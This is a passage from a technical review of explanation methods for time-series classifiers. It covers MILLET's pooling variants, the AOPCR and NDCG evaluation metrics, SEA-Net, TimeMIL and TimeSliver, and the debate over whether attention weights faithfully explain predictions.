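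| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance, washing machine | 0 | 4 | 4 | −2 | 1.50 |
| Instance, tumble dryer | 0 | −1 | −1 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Attention weight, both classes | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | |
| Conjunctive, washing machine | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | −1.0 | 1.35 |
| Conjunctive, tumble dryer | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 2.0 | 0.10 |

The attention weight of 0.5 shows that the spike is fairly important, but not which class it supports. Conjunctive pooling multiplies this shared weight by a signed score for each class, so the same spike counts against "washing machine" and for "tumble dryer". In a real washing machine recording, MILLET's map also marked short spikes as evidence against the predicted class.

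These maps are class-conditional, but subtracting one conjunctive map from the other gives a valid contrastive map, because each averages exactly to its class score. Here the contrastive map is (0, 4, 4, −3), which averages to 1.25, the difference between the two class scores.

### How different the four poolings are

Because MILLET's output layer is linear, the four designs are more alike than their names suggest. Instance pooling computes the same class score as ordinary global average pooling, since averaging before or after weighting gives the same result. Its map is the class activation map plus the constant $b_c$ at every time point, so both maps rank the time points in the same order.

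MILLET also adds a fixed code for each position to the feature vectors, so that the pooling can use the timing of events. With instance pooling, if $e_t$ is the code for time $t$, the map gains $w_c \cdot e_t$ at that time in every recording. The class score gains only the average of these terms, which is another constant. Position codes therefore cannot help instance pooling distinguish one recording from another, but they add a fixed pattern to its maps. In pooling methods that use an attention weight, the codes can influence the prediction through that weight.

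Attention and additive pooling also compute identical class scores. Conjunctive pooling differs only in that it multiplies $b_c$ by the average attention weight. Early and colleagues expected conjunctive pooling to be more robust because its classifier cannot rely on attention to alter the features first, but this makes little difference when the classifier is a linear layer. Their FCN reached an average accuracy of 0.781 on the UCR data with attention pooling and 0.835 with additive pooling. Since the two methods compute the same scores, the gap must come from the training runs or the implementation.

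The methods do differ in their maps. Attention pooling's map is $a_t$ alone, which is the same for every class, although the same network could produce $a_t\,(w_c \cdot z_t)$ instead. Additive pooling applies the attention weight twice, once in the prediction and again in the map. In the example, its map for "washing machine" would be (0, 2.56, 2.56, −0.5), which averages to 1.16 instead of the class score of 1.35.

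### Two ways to score a ranking

Early and colleagues measure the quality of the maps with a perturbation test and a ground-truth test. The perturbation test is AOPCR, short for "area over the perturbation curve to random". It removes the time points in order of importance, 5% of the series at a time up to half of it, and averages the drop in the class score over the ten steps:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\big(s_c - s_c^{(i)}\big),$$

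where $s_c^{(i)}$ is the score after $i$ steps. AOPCR subtracts the average result for three random orders. If the map's order lowers the score by 6 on average and random orders lower it by 2, AOPCR is 4. A negative value means that the map did worse than chance.

The test deletes points instead of overwriting them, so no replacement value can resemble a class. But deletion joins distant parts of the series, and the convolutional filters then run across these joins.

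AOPCR also has no fixed scale. Doubling all of a network's class scores doubles its AOPCR without changing any prediction or ranking. Rehman and Mondal trained the same MILLET network with two recipes and got an AOPCR of 12.1 with the original recipe and 2.5 with their own. The original recipe trains for longer and omits label smoothing, a technique that discourages extreme class scores. The maps with the higher AOPCR did slightly worse on the ground-truth test. AOPCR values from different papers are therefore not comparable.

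The ground-truth test is NDCG@$n$ (normalised discounted cumulative gain), a measure from research on search engines. If the class pattern covers $n$ time points, it looks at the $n$ highest-ranked points and gives more credit for hits near the top:

$$\mathrm{NDCG@}n = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j/\log_2(j+1)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} 1/\log_2(j+1)},$$

where $r_j$ is 1 if the point at rank $j$ lies inside the pattern and 0 otherwise. With a pattern of two points, a map that gets only its first choice right scores 1/1.63 = 0.61, and one that gets only its second choice right scores 0.63/1.63 = 0.39. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores on average the share of the series that the pattern covers.

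### Results on WebTraffic

To use the second measure, Early and colleagues created WebTraffic, a synthetic dataset that imitates a week of visits to a website, recorded every ten minutes (1,008 points). It has 500 training and 500 test series in ten classes. One class is plain traffic with a daily and weekly rhythm. In eight others, the traffic changes for between six hours and two days, for example with a peak, a cutoff to nearly zero, added noise or a stretch that runs backwards. The last class has isolated spikes throughout the week.

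The table gives AOPCR and NDCG for each network. The MILLET and SHAP columns show the best result among the four poolings, chosen separately for each network and measure.

| Network | Class activation map | SHAP | MILLET |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 12.8, 0.53 | 2.0, 0.28 | 14.5, 0.54 |
| ResNet | 21.0, 0.58 | 0.0, 0.26 | 24.9, 0.59 |
| InceptionTime | 12.5, 0.71 | −4.0, 0.26 | 13.2, 0.70 |
| Mean | 15.4, 0.61 | −0.7, 0.27 | 17.5, 0.61 |

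MILLET's lead over class activation mapping is modest, and on NDCG there is practically none. More than half of the difference in mean AOPCR comes from ResNet, which also has the largest values. Choosing the best pooling method each time increases the difference too. Instance pooling alone averages 16.4 and additive pooling 16.6. With InceptionTime, the most accurate network, conjunctive pooling scored 11.1 on AOPCR and 0.69 on NDCG, both lower than the class activation map's scores.

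Instance pooling ranks time points by the same formula as class activation mapping, so its lead of 1.0 in mean AOPCR must come from the position codes, the other changes to training, or chance. An AOPCR difference of this size is therefore weak evidence for a better pooling formula.

SHAP did badly, but it had to score each of the 1,008 points as a separate feature using only 500 sampled combinations. The comparison left out versions that group points into segments, because their maps are coarser. On WebTraffic, SHAP's NDCG of 0.27 is better than the roughly 0.15 expected from a random ranking, but its AOPCR is slightly worse than chance. SHAP was more clearly worse on speed. On a UCR dataset of fish outlines, it needed more than six seconds per explanation, over 800 times as long as MILLET took to produce both a prediction and a map.

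For the cutoff class, MILLET mostly marked the beginning and end of the flat stretch, much as other methods did with level shifts. This lowers NDCG, but it may accurately show what the network used. The maps also helped to explain errors. The best network recognised only 76% of the series with a peak and classified most of the rest as plain traffic. In some of these misclassified series, the map for "peak" had positive values in the right place, so the network had detected the peak, but the evidence was too weak to decide the class.

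### Results on real data

The UCR datasets have no known pattern locations, so only AOPCR is available there. On 85 of them, Early and colleagues averaged the predictions of five networks of each kind:

| Map | FCN | ResNet | InceptionTime | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class activation map, original network | 6.53 | 6.45 | 4.14 | 5.71 |
| Attention pooling | 0.47 | 1.51 | −0.94 | 0.35 |
| Instance pooling | 6.93 | 5.90 | 3.97 | 5.60 |
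| Additive pooling | 6.30 | 5.87 | 5.08 | 5.75 |
| Conjunctive pooling | 6.50 | 6.01 | 4.76 | 5.76 |
| Best MILLET pooling for each network | 6.93 | 6.01 | 5.08 | 6.00 |

The last row beats the original networks by 0.29, but it uses a different pooling method for each network. No single pooling method beats the original networks by more than 0.05, and with ResNet they all do worse than the original. The gain is larger for single networks than for groups of five, with additive pooling at 5.98 and the original networks at 5.42.

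Attention pooling does barely better than a random order. Its class scores follow the same formula as those of additive pooling, which reached 5.75, so the weak result is mainly due to what goes into the map. The attention weights alone do not contain the network's information about each class.

Conjunctive pooling raised the average accuracy over the three networks from 0.841 to 0.846, so a practitioner can choose it without losing accuracy. Someone who already has a trained network with global average pooling can instead get maps of similar quality from class activation mapping, without retraining.

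### Separate weights and selected points

Rehman and Mondal criticise conjunctive pooling because all classes share one attention weight at each time point, so it cannot drop a time point for one class and keep it for another. Their SEA-Net gives each class its own weight $a_{t,c}$, which multiplies that class's score as before.

They also object to averaging over the whole series. If only ten points out of 1,000 contain the evidence, each gets a thousandth of the weight in the class score, and small values elsewhere can outweigh them. Their best models therefore average only the largest products for each class, typically the top 10%.

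On WebTraffic, SEA-Net had an accuracy of 0.931 and an NDCG of 0.765, compared with 0.888 and 0.681 for a MILLET network trained with the same recipe. SEA-Net has 41,000 parameters, about a tenth as many as MILLET. In a separate experiment with one training run per setting, selecting the top 10% of points gave an NDCG of 0.755, compared with 0.722 when the network averaged all points. Selecting 5% was worse than selecting 10%. SEA-Net's advantage may be smaller on other data, because Rehman and Mondal also used WebTraffic to design the model. On the 85 UCR datasets, SEA-Net was less accurate than MILLET, at 0.810 compared with 0.827.

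Selecting points can make the map misrepresent how a score was computed. In the washing machine example, keeping the top half of the products for each class leaves 3.2 and 3.2 for "washing machine", so its score becomes 3.2 and the spike's −1.0 no longer affects it. But according to the published formula, the map still shows the products at all time points, so the spike would still appear as evidence against "washing machine". Setting the unselected points to zero in the map would correct this.

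### TimeMIL and the class token

Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *TimeMIL*, object to MILLET on different grounds, arguing that with several classes it no longer follows the classical rule of multiple instance learning. They restore the rule by treating each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so a recording belongs to class $c$ if at least one of its time points is positive for $c$. This suits a class with a distinctive event, but not one defined by the absence of events, like the plain traffic in WebTraffic.

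Their network, TimeMIL, passes the features from an InceptionTime network, along with a class token, through two transformer layers. Before each layer, it adds position information, which it computes by filtering the features with three learned wavelets (short waves that fade out on both sides). The class token alone determines the prediction.

TimeMIL averaged 77.4% accuracy on 26 UEA datasets. In the same setting, conjunctive pooling reached 74.6%, attention pooling 73.9% and plain averaging 71.5%. Without position information, TimeMIL still reached 76.1%, so most of its lead comes from letting time points exchange information.

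TimeMIL explains its predictions less well than MILLET does. Its rule assigns each time point a hypothetical label for every class, but the network never computes these labels. Chen and colleagues instead read importance from the class token's attention weights, which form a single map for all classes and have no negative values. They report that TimeMIL locates patterns accurately, but they support this with only a few example maps, some of them from real recordings where the pattern locations are unknown. Chefer and colleagues' gradient-weighted attention could produce a separate map for each class from the same network.

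### TimeSliver: symbols and a linear sum

Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSliver*, also want class scores that split into contributions from each part of the series, but they leave out attention. Their network describes every short segment in two ways. A convolutional layer turns segment $k$ into a learned feature vector with entries $Q_{kj}$. Separately, the program sorts each channel's values into a fixed number of bins, such as low and high, and records the share $Z_{ki}$ of the segment's points that fall into bin $i$. It then multiplies the two descriptions and adds up the results over all segments:

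$$P_{ij} = \sum_k Z_{ki}\,Q_{kj}, \qquad s_c = \sum_{i,j} w^c_{ij}\,P_{ij}.$$

The entry $P_{ij}$ measures how strongly feature $j$ occurs in segments whose values fall into bin $i$. The size of $P$ does not depend on the length of the series, and a linear layer turns $P$ into class scores. Apart from any constant, segment $k$ therefore contributes exactly $\sum_{i,j} w^c_{ij} Z_{ki} Q_{kj}$ to the score of class $c$.

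For example, a series of two low values followed by two high ones has three overlapping segments of two points. The shares of low and high values in them are (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). Suppose the network has one feature, with values 1, 2 and 4 for the three segments. The entry of $P$ for "low" is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, and the entry for "high" is 0 + 1 + 4 = 5. If the class weights are −1 for "low" and 1 for "high", the class score is −2 + 5 = 3, to which the segments contribute −1, 0 and 4.

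Pandey and colleagues process these contributions before reporting them. For each bin-feature pair, they separate the products that raise the score from those that lower it and divide each group by its largest value. They then multiply the results by the size of the weight and sum each group, which gives each segment a positive and a negative attribution.

| | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
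| Exact contribution | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| Positive attribution | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Negative attribution | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The division is meant to stop segments with large values from dominating, but it also discards real differences in size. Segment 3 adds four times as much as segment 1 subtracts, yet both have an attribution of 1. Segment 2 has no net effect but gets the highest possible negative attribution. The attributions add up to the class score only in special cases, such as when all the evidence is positive and the program skips the division. They are also unsuitable for subtracting one class's map from another's, unlike the exact contributions.

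### What the tests of TimeSliver show

Pandey and colleagues tested the positive attributions on four synthetic datasets with known pattern locations. FreqSum is the task with two short waves that Turbé and colleagues used. The two SeqComb datasets have rising and falling stretches in one or four channels, and LowVar has a stretch with unusually little variation. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve. The "signed products" variant does not separate positive from negative evidence, so it stays closer to the exact contributions.

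| Dataset | Random | Transformer attention | Best rival | TimeSliver, signed products | TimeSliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqSum | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| SeqComb, one channel | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| SeqComb, four channels | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| LowVar | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

TimeSliver located the patterns better than all 12 other methods, while a transformer's attention weights did no better than chance. The SeqComb results are harder to interpret because the signed products score much lower than the adjusted attributions, even though they follow the network's arithmetic more closely. The adjustment apparently makes the map match the planted pattern better at the expense of matching the network's calculation. To learn what the network did, it helps to look at the exact contributions as well.

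Most of the rival methods were used to explain a separate convolutional network, so the results also depend on how that model behaves, not just on the quality of the explanations. The comparison leaves out MILLET. Pandey and colleagues note that it had not been extended to multivariate series, but three of their seven datasets have only one channel, and Chen and colleagues had already used conjunctive pooling on multivariate data.

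The other three datasets contain animal sounds, brain waves during sleep, and FordA's engine recordings. For these, the researchers kept only the highest-ranked time points, set the rest to zero, and trained four kinds of network on the result. On the sleep data, with up to 20% of the points kept, average accuracy was 72.6% with TimeSliver's ranking and 71.2% with that of integrated gradients, the next best method. The margins on the other two datasets were about one percentage point.

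On the sleep data, accuracy averaged 84% across all shares of retained points, although the same four kinds of network reached only 68% to 78% on complete recordings. Pandey and colleagues conclude that the recordings contain segments that mislead the classifier. Another possible explanation is that the masks reveal the class. A map depends on the class it explains, so a new network may be able to infer something about the class from the positions of the retained points, whatever their values.

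The test for negative attributions zeroed the 2% of points with the most negative evidence, which should raise the score of the predicted class. On the sleep data, the score rose by 0.26 on average, compared with 0.16 for integrated gradients, though the results varied widely. On the other two datasets, it hardly changed. The paper infers that most of those recordings contain no evidence against the predicted class, but the attributions may instead have missed such evidence.

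TimeSliver averaged 75.6% accuracy on 26 UEA datasets, ahead of the 74.3% of the best rivals in the paper. TimeMIL, which was not among those rivals, had a reported average of 77.4% on the same datasets. TimeSliver was less accurate than the best of the other networks on two of the datasets in the explanation study, with 72% against 78% on the sleep data and 88% against 93% on FordA.

### A score for a window

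In all these models, a score at time $t$ belongs to a feature vector that depends on more than the input value $x_t$. Suppose a filter averages three neighbouring points and the series is (0, 0, 6, 0, 0). The features are (0, 2, 2, 2, 0), so instance pooling gives points 2, 3 and 4 the same score, though only point 3 differs from zero. MILLET's maps for the spike class in WebTraffic show this effect, marking a region around each spike.

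The window is 14 points wide in an FCN but can be far wider in deeper networks. In Rehman and Mondal's main model, it is 667 points wide, about two thirds of a WebTraffic series, because the filters have up to 23 weights, with gaps between them that grow from layer to layer. Rehman and Mondal nevertheless describe SEA-Net's feature vectors as summaries of a local region. The network may rely mostly on the middle of the window, but the design doesn't guarantee it.

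Transformer layers remove the limit, which is partly why Rehman and Mondal rejected them for SEA-Net. In TimeMIL, the vector at time $t$ may already contain information from the whole recording when the class token attends to it in the second layer. TimeSliver has the narrowest windows, with segments of at most ten points in the explanation study. On FreqSum, longer segments made TimeSliver's maps less precise, while single points were too short for the network to recognise the patterns.

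The sums in MILLET and TimeSliver are therefore exact for feature vectors but not for measurements. To find which measurements contributed to the score of a single time point or segment, a user can apply integrated gradients or occlusion to the input. The user must then choose a baseline or replacement value, which the built-in map does not require.

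## Why can attention weights misrepresent what a model used?

In Pandey and colleagues' tests, a transformer's attention weights located planted patterns no better than chance. One reason to distrust the weights is that they are the same for every class, but they can also mislead someone who only wants to know which time points mattered at all.

### What the weight multiplies

In a network with a single attention layer, time point $j$ contributes $a_j\,(w_c \cdot v_j)$ to the score of class $c$, so its attention weight $a_j$ is only one of two factors. Suppose two time points have attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and $w_c \cdot v_j$ is 0.1 for the first and 5 for the second. The first point then contributes 0.09 and the second 0.5, so the second supplies 85% of the score with a tenth of the attention. If $w_c \cdot v_j$ were −5 for the second point, that point would be strong evidence against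 the class, but the attention weights would be the same.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured this effect in BERT, a transformer trained on text to fill in hidden words. They compared each attention weight with the length of the vector it multiplies. Earlier studies had found that BERT gives high attention weights to the marker that separates two passages. The vectors at that marker were short, and they tended to be shorter when the marker received more attention (a rank correlation of −0.69). For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. The result supports an earlier suggestion that BERT directs attention to the marker when there is no useful information to gather. A time-series transformer might use a flat stretch of the recording in the same way, and its attention map would then highlight a stretch that contributes little.

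Multiplying each attention weight by the length of its vector accounts for the vector's size but not its direction. A long vector at right angles to the class weights $w_c$ can still get a large value, even though it adds nothing to the score of class $c$. Gradient-weighted attention accounts for both size and direction.

### Interchangeable hidden states

The values can also make the weights irrelevant. If two time points have the same hidden state $h$, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the output $0.9h + 0.1h = h$, and so does any other pair of weights that sums to one.

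Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, found that LSTMs trained on text come fairly close to this situation. They measured conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all hidden states, which equals 1 when they all point the same way. It ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across their datasets. On film reviews it was 0.69, compared with 0.08 for random directions. Adding a penalty on conicity during training reduced it to 0.08, while accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.5%.

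Different weights can give the same output even when the hidden states differ from one another. If three time points have values of 0, 1 and 2, the weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) both produce 1. Brunner, Liu and colleagues proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) that this generally happens when the sequence has at least two more positions than each value vector has entries. With 64-entry value vectors, as in BERT, and a token for each of 512 time points, the weights could change in at least 447 independent directions without changing the output. A network that cuts the series into a few dozen segments may avoid the problem.

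Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. The remaining values can be negative, so they may no longer form a probability distribution. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a projection that keeps the weights a probability distribution. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) proposes changing the network instead, for instance by making the value vectors longer.

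### Information from other time points

An attention weight belongs to a hidden state, which may already contain information from elsewhere in the series. Suppose a burst at time point 4 identifies the class. An LSTM can carry that information forward in its hidden state, and the attention layer can pick it up at time point 10. The map then highlights point 10, where the recording may show nothing unusual. In a transformer, every layer after the first receives vectors that already mix information from different positions. Brunner and colleagues found that each word's contribution to its own vector in BERT shrank from layer to layer, although it usually remained the largest single contribution.

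Mixing may also explain why the LSTMs in Mohankumar and colleagues' study attended so much to punctuation. In one set of reviews, punctuation made up 11% of the text but received 28.6% of the attention. A full stop means little by itself, but its hidden state can summarise the sentence before it.

### Routes around attention, and many layers

Transformers also pass information around the attention step. A residual connection adds each position's original vector $x_i$ to what attention collects, and layer normalisation (LN) rescales the sum:

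$$\tilde{x}_i = \mathrm{LN}\Big(\sum_j a_{ij} f(x_j) + x_i\Big),$$

where $f$ turns an input vector into the value that attention adds up. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, calculated how much of each new vector comes from other positions. Judged by BERT's attention weights alone, the share is 97%. With vector lengths, the residual connection and normalisation included, it is 19%. The smallest version of BERT they studied reached 37%, so the small transformers common in time-series work may mix more than large language models do.

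How much this matters depends on which vectors the last layer uses. If it uses the vectors at all positions, a time point can influence the class score even if no other position attends to it. If it uses only a class token, which starts out the same for every recording, information about the recording can reach that token only through attention. In that design, residual connections even make the weights easier to interpret, because they keep each vector closer to the input at its own position.

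Combining many sets of weights is another problem. Averaging over heads counts every head equally, although one head's values may be ten times as large as another's. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews experiments that removed whole heads. In these experiments, the heads with the highest attention weights were not always the most important.

In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed two ways to combine attention weights across layers. Rollout multiplies the weights along a path, while attention flow treats them as the capacities of pipes, so the smallest weight sets the limit. A path with weights of 0.5 and 0.4 therefore counts as 0.2 in rollout and 0.4 in flow. They tested both on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. For comparison, they blanked out each word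 in turn and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. Raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.69 with this measure in the first layer, but between −0.11 and 0.29 in the others. By the last layer, rollout reached 0.71 and flow 0.70. On a larger model that judges the sentiment of sentences, no method had a correlation above 0.14 with gradients.

Rollout also assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally, which *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) calls unjustified. Under that assumption, the share from other positions in BERT is 49%, but Kobayashi and colleagues measured 19%. Neither rollout nor flow accounts for the value vectors.

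### "Attention is not explanation"

Three papers in 2019 tested whether attention weights explain the predictions of networks that process text. Jain and Wallace (*Attention is not Explanation*, 2019) reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Their main network was an LSTM that reads the text in both directions, followed by one attention layer.

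For the first test, they compared the weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which record how much the prediction changes without a given word. They used Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was between 0.08 and 0.47 for gradients and between 0.05 and 0.44 for leave-one-out, depending on the dataset and class. In a simpler network, where each hidden state depends on a single word, the correlation with gradients was between 0.48 and 0.84.

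Gradients and leave-one-out can also miss important inputs when the evidence is saturated or redundant, so a low correlation does not show that attention is the inaccurate measure. The gap between the two networks is better evidence, because it suggests that attention agrees less with the other measures when the hidden states mix information from many words.

For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network's hidden states and changed only the attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random often barely affected the prediction. For each text, they then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output probabilities by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between the weights by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and at most 0.69. For many texts, the divergence came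 close to the maximum. In one negative film review, moving the network's attention from "waste" to "was" left the prediction unchanged.

The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital discharge notes. When the network predicted diabetes, changing the attention weights changed the prediction considerably, probably because a few words are enough to indicate diabetes. When it predicted no diabetes, very different weights gave the same prediction. Averaging over both classes would have hidden this difference, as with the perturbation tests on time series.

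### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned alongside the rest of the network, whereas Jain and Wallace chose the weights freely for each text. A two-class prediction is a single number, so many different sets of weights over the 179 words of an average film review can produce it. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false.

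They proposed four tests. The first trains the same LSTM with all attention weights equal, to check whether the task needs attention. The second trains eight networks from different random starts and measures how much their attention weights vary. The third gives the LSTM's attention weights to a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a simple network that processes each word separately, and checks whether they help it classify. The fourth trains a complete rival network to imitate the original's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. The table gives the F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for the first and third tests. The last column uses weights from the rival network.

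| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | MLP, equal weights | MLP, own weights | MLP, LSTM's weights | MLP, rival's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Film sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

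On the film sentences and two news datasets not shown here, learned attention improved the LSTM by less than 0.01. Weights that add so little to performance cannot explain much, and shuffling them has little effect, as expected.

In the second test, the weights varied little between random starts on the film sentences but varied a good deal for the negative class of the diabetes task. The extreme alternatives that Jain and Wallace found for that class are therefore less surprising. But stable weights are not necessarily faithful. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026), a study of fake speech, found stable attention in two settings but evidence that it was faithful in only one.

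The third test shows that the LSTM's weights contain information about which words matter, since the MLP performs better with them than with weights it learns itself. The test does not show that the LSTM relied on those words. The LSTM also computes its weights after processing the whole text, so the weights may pass some of its conclusion to the MLP.

The fourth test gives each side some support. On the film reviews, a rival network reached a divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum, with an F1 score of 0.905. So very different attention can arise in a properly trained network, not only in a search over single texts. On the diabetes task, however, the score fell to 0.690 at a similar divergence (0.646). The rivals' weights also worked poorly when used to guide the MLP on every dataset except anemia, and on the two film datasets they did worse than equal weights.

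### Do alternative weights refute an explanation?

Whether attention weights misrepresent what a model used depends on what they are meant to explain. Suppose two time points share a hidden state that gives class 1 a score of 4. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, they contribute 3.6 and 0.4. These contributions correctly describe the calculation, even though weights of 0.1 and 0.9 would also have given 4. But the prediction did not depend on the first point, because the network could have reached the same score with no weight on that point. Someone looking at a heat map of the weights will probably assume that the prediction depended on the points with the most weight.

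Conversely, weights can mislead even when no others would give the same class score. In the example with values of 0.1 and 5, the score is 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.59, and only one pair of weights that sum to one gives this result. Yet those weights rank the two points in the wrong order. Whether alternatives exist therefore doesn't settle whether a given set of weights is a good explanation.

### Removing weights

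Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested more directly whether a model's predictions depend on its attention weights. They set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Their networks sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten classes.

Removing the highest weight changed between 9% and 14% of the predictions, depending on the dataset, while removing a random weight changed between 2% and 5%. So the highest weight carries some information about importance. But most predictions stayed the same without it, even though the attention layer in these networks usually covered ten sentences or fewer. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence is often spread over several sentences, any one of which is enough for the prediction.

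The next test removed attention weights one after another until the prediction changed. A good ranking should need few removals. In ten of the 16 networks whose hidden states included some context, ranking the weights by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking them by attention for more than half of the texts. In all 16, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. Ranking by the product of gradient and attention weight often did slightly better than ranking by gradient alone.

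The comparison is a somewhat unfair test of attention as a general measure of importance, because only the gradient is specific to the predicted class. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that a high attention weight may mark evidence for another class. Removing that evidence would strengthen the prediction rather than change it. Still, this is a good reason not to rely on the weights alone to explain the predicted class.

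They also varied how far the hidden states could mix information across words. LSTM-like networks that read the whole text often kept their prediction until most of the attention weights were removed. Networks with convolutions over a few neighbouring words changed their prediction sooner, and networks without mixing changed it soonest. In the last group, attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did or better. Together with Jain and Wallace's correlations, this is strong evidence that mixing causes much of the problem.

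### Tying hidden states to their inputs

If mixing is the cause, keeping each hidden state close to its own input should help. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, observe that a classifier has no incentive to preserve individual words, since training rewards it only for the correct class. They tried several remedies with an LSTM. The simplest attaches the word's input vector $e_t$ to its hidden state $h_t$. Another, called tying, adds a penalty to the training objective for the distance between the two:

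$$\frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t - e_t\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A third also trains the network to guess masked words. The table shows F1 scores in percent and, after the comma, how many points the score dropped when Tutek and Šnajder shuffled the trained network's attention weights.

| Dataset | Ordinary LSTM | Input attached | Tying | Masked words |
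|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentences | 84.2, −5.0 | 83.7, −4.7 | 83.5, −18.0 | 82.8, −15.6 |
| World or business news | 95.9, −3.9 | 95.9, −2.6 | 95.0, −14.6 | 95.2, −6.6 |
| Film reviews | 88.3, −13.4 | 88.3, −14.0 | 87.1, −43.3 | 87.5, −26.5 |
| Anemia | 92.4, −22.4 | 92.8, −22.2 | 91.3, −27.6 | 89.7, −37.7 |

Tying made the predictions depend much more on the weights but lowered F1 by about one point. Attaching the input made little difference on these datasets, perhaps because the network can still use the mixed part of the vector and ignore the rest.

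To see why, Tutek and Šnajder split the output into a sum of one score per word, $\sum_t a_t (W h_t + b)$, where $W$ and $b$ belong to the output layer. In the ordinary LSTM, most words in an example sentence gave nearly the same probability on their own as the whole sentence did, so moving attention among those words would hardly change the prediction. With tying, the model was close to undecided on neutral words.

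This solves the problem of interchangeable hidden states but not the problem of values with different sizes. In the two-weight example, swapping 0.9 and 0.1 raises the class score from 0.59 to 4.51, so the network passes the shuffling test even though its attention ranks the points wrongly. Tutek and Šnajder do not consider the remedy sufficient. In preliminary runs with two and three LSTM layers, its benefit tended to shrink.

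*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) proposes multiplying each weighted hidden state by a learned score that depends on the word but not its context. In one version, this improved explanations based on the product of attention and gradient. Removing the word with the highest product changed 14.0% of predictions, up from 11.7%. It did not improve explanations based on attention alone, where the figure fell from 8.4% to 7.3%.

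### What carries over to time series

The argument about values is simple arithmetic, so it holds for any data. The evidence on mixing should also apply to time series, since recurrent networks and transformers process measurements in much the same way as words. Replacing the learned weights with equal ones is an easy first test for any time-series network with attention. Hsieh and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they compared LAXCAT with plain averages.

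The experiments with alternative weights need more care because neighbouring time points are strongly correlated. In an FCN, two adjacent feature vectors are computed from windows that share 13 of their 14 points, so the vectors will often be nearly equal. Moving all the attention from point 50 to point 51 would then leave the prediction almost unchanged, and a person would see the same stretch highlighted. But the Jensen–Shannon divergence would be at its maximum of 0.69, because it ignores distance in time. A search for alternative weights could therefore make a usable map look like a serious failure. Alternatives in a distant part of the series would be more worrying, and adding up the attention within segments before comparing would separate the two cases.

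Correlation also makes removing one input at a time less informative, for the same reason that occluding single points can miss a peak. The removal test works better on whole segments or channels, and *CVTA* (2026) applies it to groups of variables in a time-series model.

Tying is harder to transfer to time series. A word has some meaning by itself, but a single accelerometer reading cannot distinguish walking from running, and a hidden state tied closely to it would lose the shape that the classifier needs. It would make more sense to tie the state to a short segment. The masked-word task needs a similar change, because a network can often predict one missing measurement from its neighbours without preserving anything about the point itself. Masking longer stretches would make this shortcut less useful. Chrysostomou and Aletras's method requires a vocabulary, which a time series has only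 after it is converted to symbols, as in Schwenke and Atzmueller's experiments.

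## What have tests on time-series models found about attention?

Raw attention weights did poorly in the time-series tests described so far. A transformer's weights located planted patterns no better than chance in the comparison with TimeSliver, and the map from MILLET's attention pooling barely beat a random order. In 2021, Crabbé and van der Schaar also found that attention weights did not match feature importance in their experiments. Newer studies report some better results, and the strongest come from methods that combine the weights with a gradient.

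### Removing the most attended inputs

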